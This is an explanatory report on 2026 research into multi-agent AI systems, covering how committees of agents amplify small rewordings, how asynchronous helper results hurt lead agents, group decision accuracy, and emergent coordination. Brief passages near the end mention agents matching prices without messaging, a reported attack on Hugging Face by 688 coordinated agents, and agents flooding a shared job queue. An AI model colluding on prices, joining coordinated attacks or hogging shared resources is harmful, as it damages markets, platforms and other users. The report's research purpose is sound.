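A team's decisions can be hard to predict even when each agent always gives the same output for the same input. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. Every run with the same text was identical, but the committees often reached a different decision when the researchers reworded or reformatted the question without changing its facts or options.

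The decisions were often less sensitive to wording when the agents judged without discussion. Letting agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 also reduced the divergence in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. Both results suggest that repeated exchanges enlarge small differences. In their later experiment, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 discussions in which a small internal change had altered the text, and three ended with a different decision. They had selected these cases, so the result shows only that such a change can alter a decision.

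The timing of messages also matters. If one helper reports that a program has passed its tests and another then changes the program, the report is out of date, but the lead agent isn't notified. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks with helpers working in parallel. The lead agents succeeded 29.7% of the time when they received all the results together, and 26.0% when results arrived one by one while they worked. All nine models did worse when results arrived separately, by 1 to 6 percentage points.

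In one case, the lead finished before a helper had delivered a file it needed. Waiting for every helper avoids this but loses some of the time saved by working in parallel. The experiment doesn't isolate timing perfectly, because the helpers ran again in each condition and may have produced different results.

Tests of single agents can also be a poor guide to what a group will do. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models.

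Coordination also varies between models. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) used statistical tests to look for coordination in groups of agents that the agents' separate behavior couldn't explain. The evidence was mixed for groups of Llama 3.1 8B but strong for the 70-billion-parameter version, and it depended on the prompt.

Groups of agents sometimes organize themselves without anyone planning it. When Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for software flaws, the agents built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaw. Agents that set prices in a simulated market matched one another's prices to the penny, though they could not send messages. The OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also organized themselves. There were 688 of them, according to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack,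 says report*.

Individual copies of a model are easier to forecast than individual people in a group, because the copies tend to make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their version of a program the same name. But this also means many copies can make the same mistake at once. When Anthropic had agents share a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, they all tried to get their own jobs accepted by sending requests as often as possible. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.
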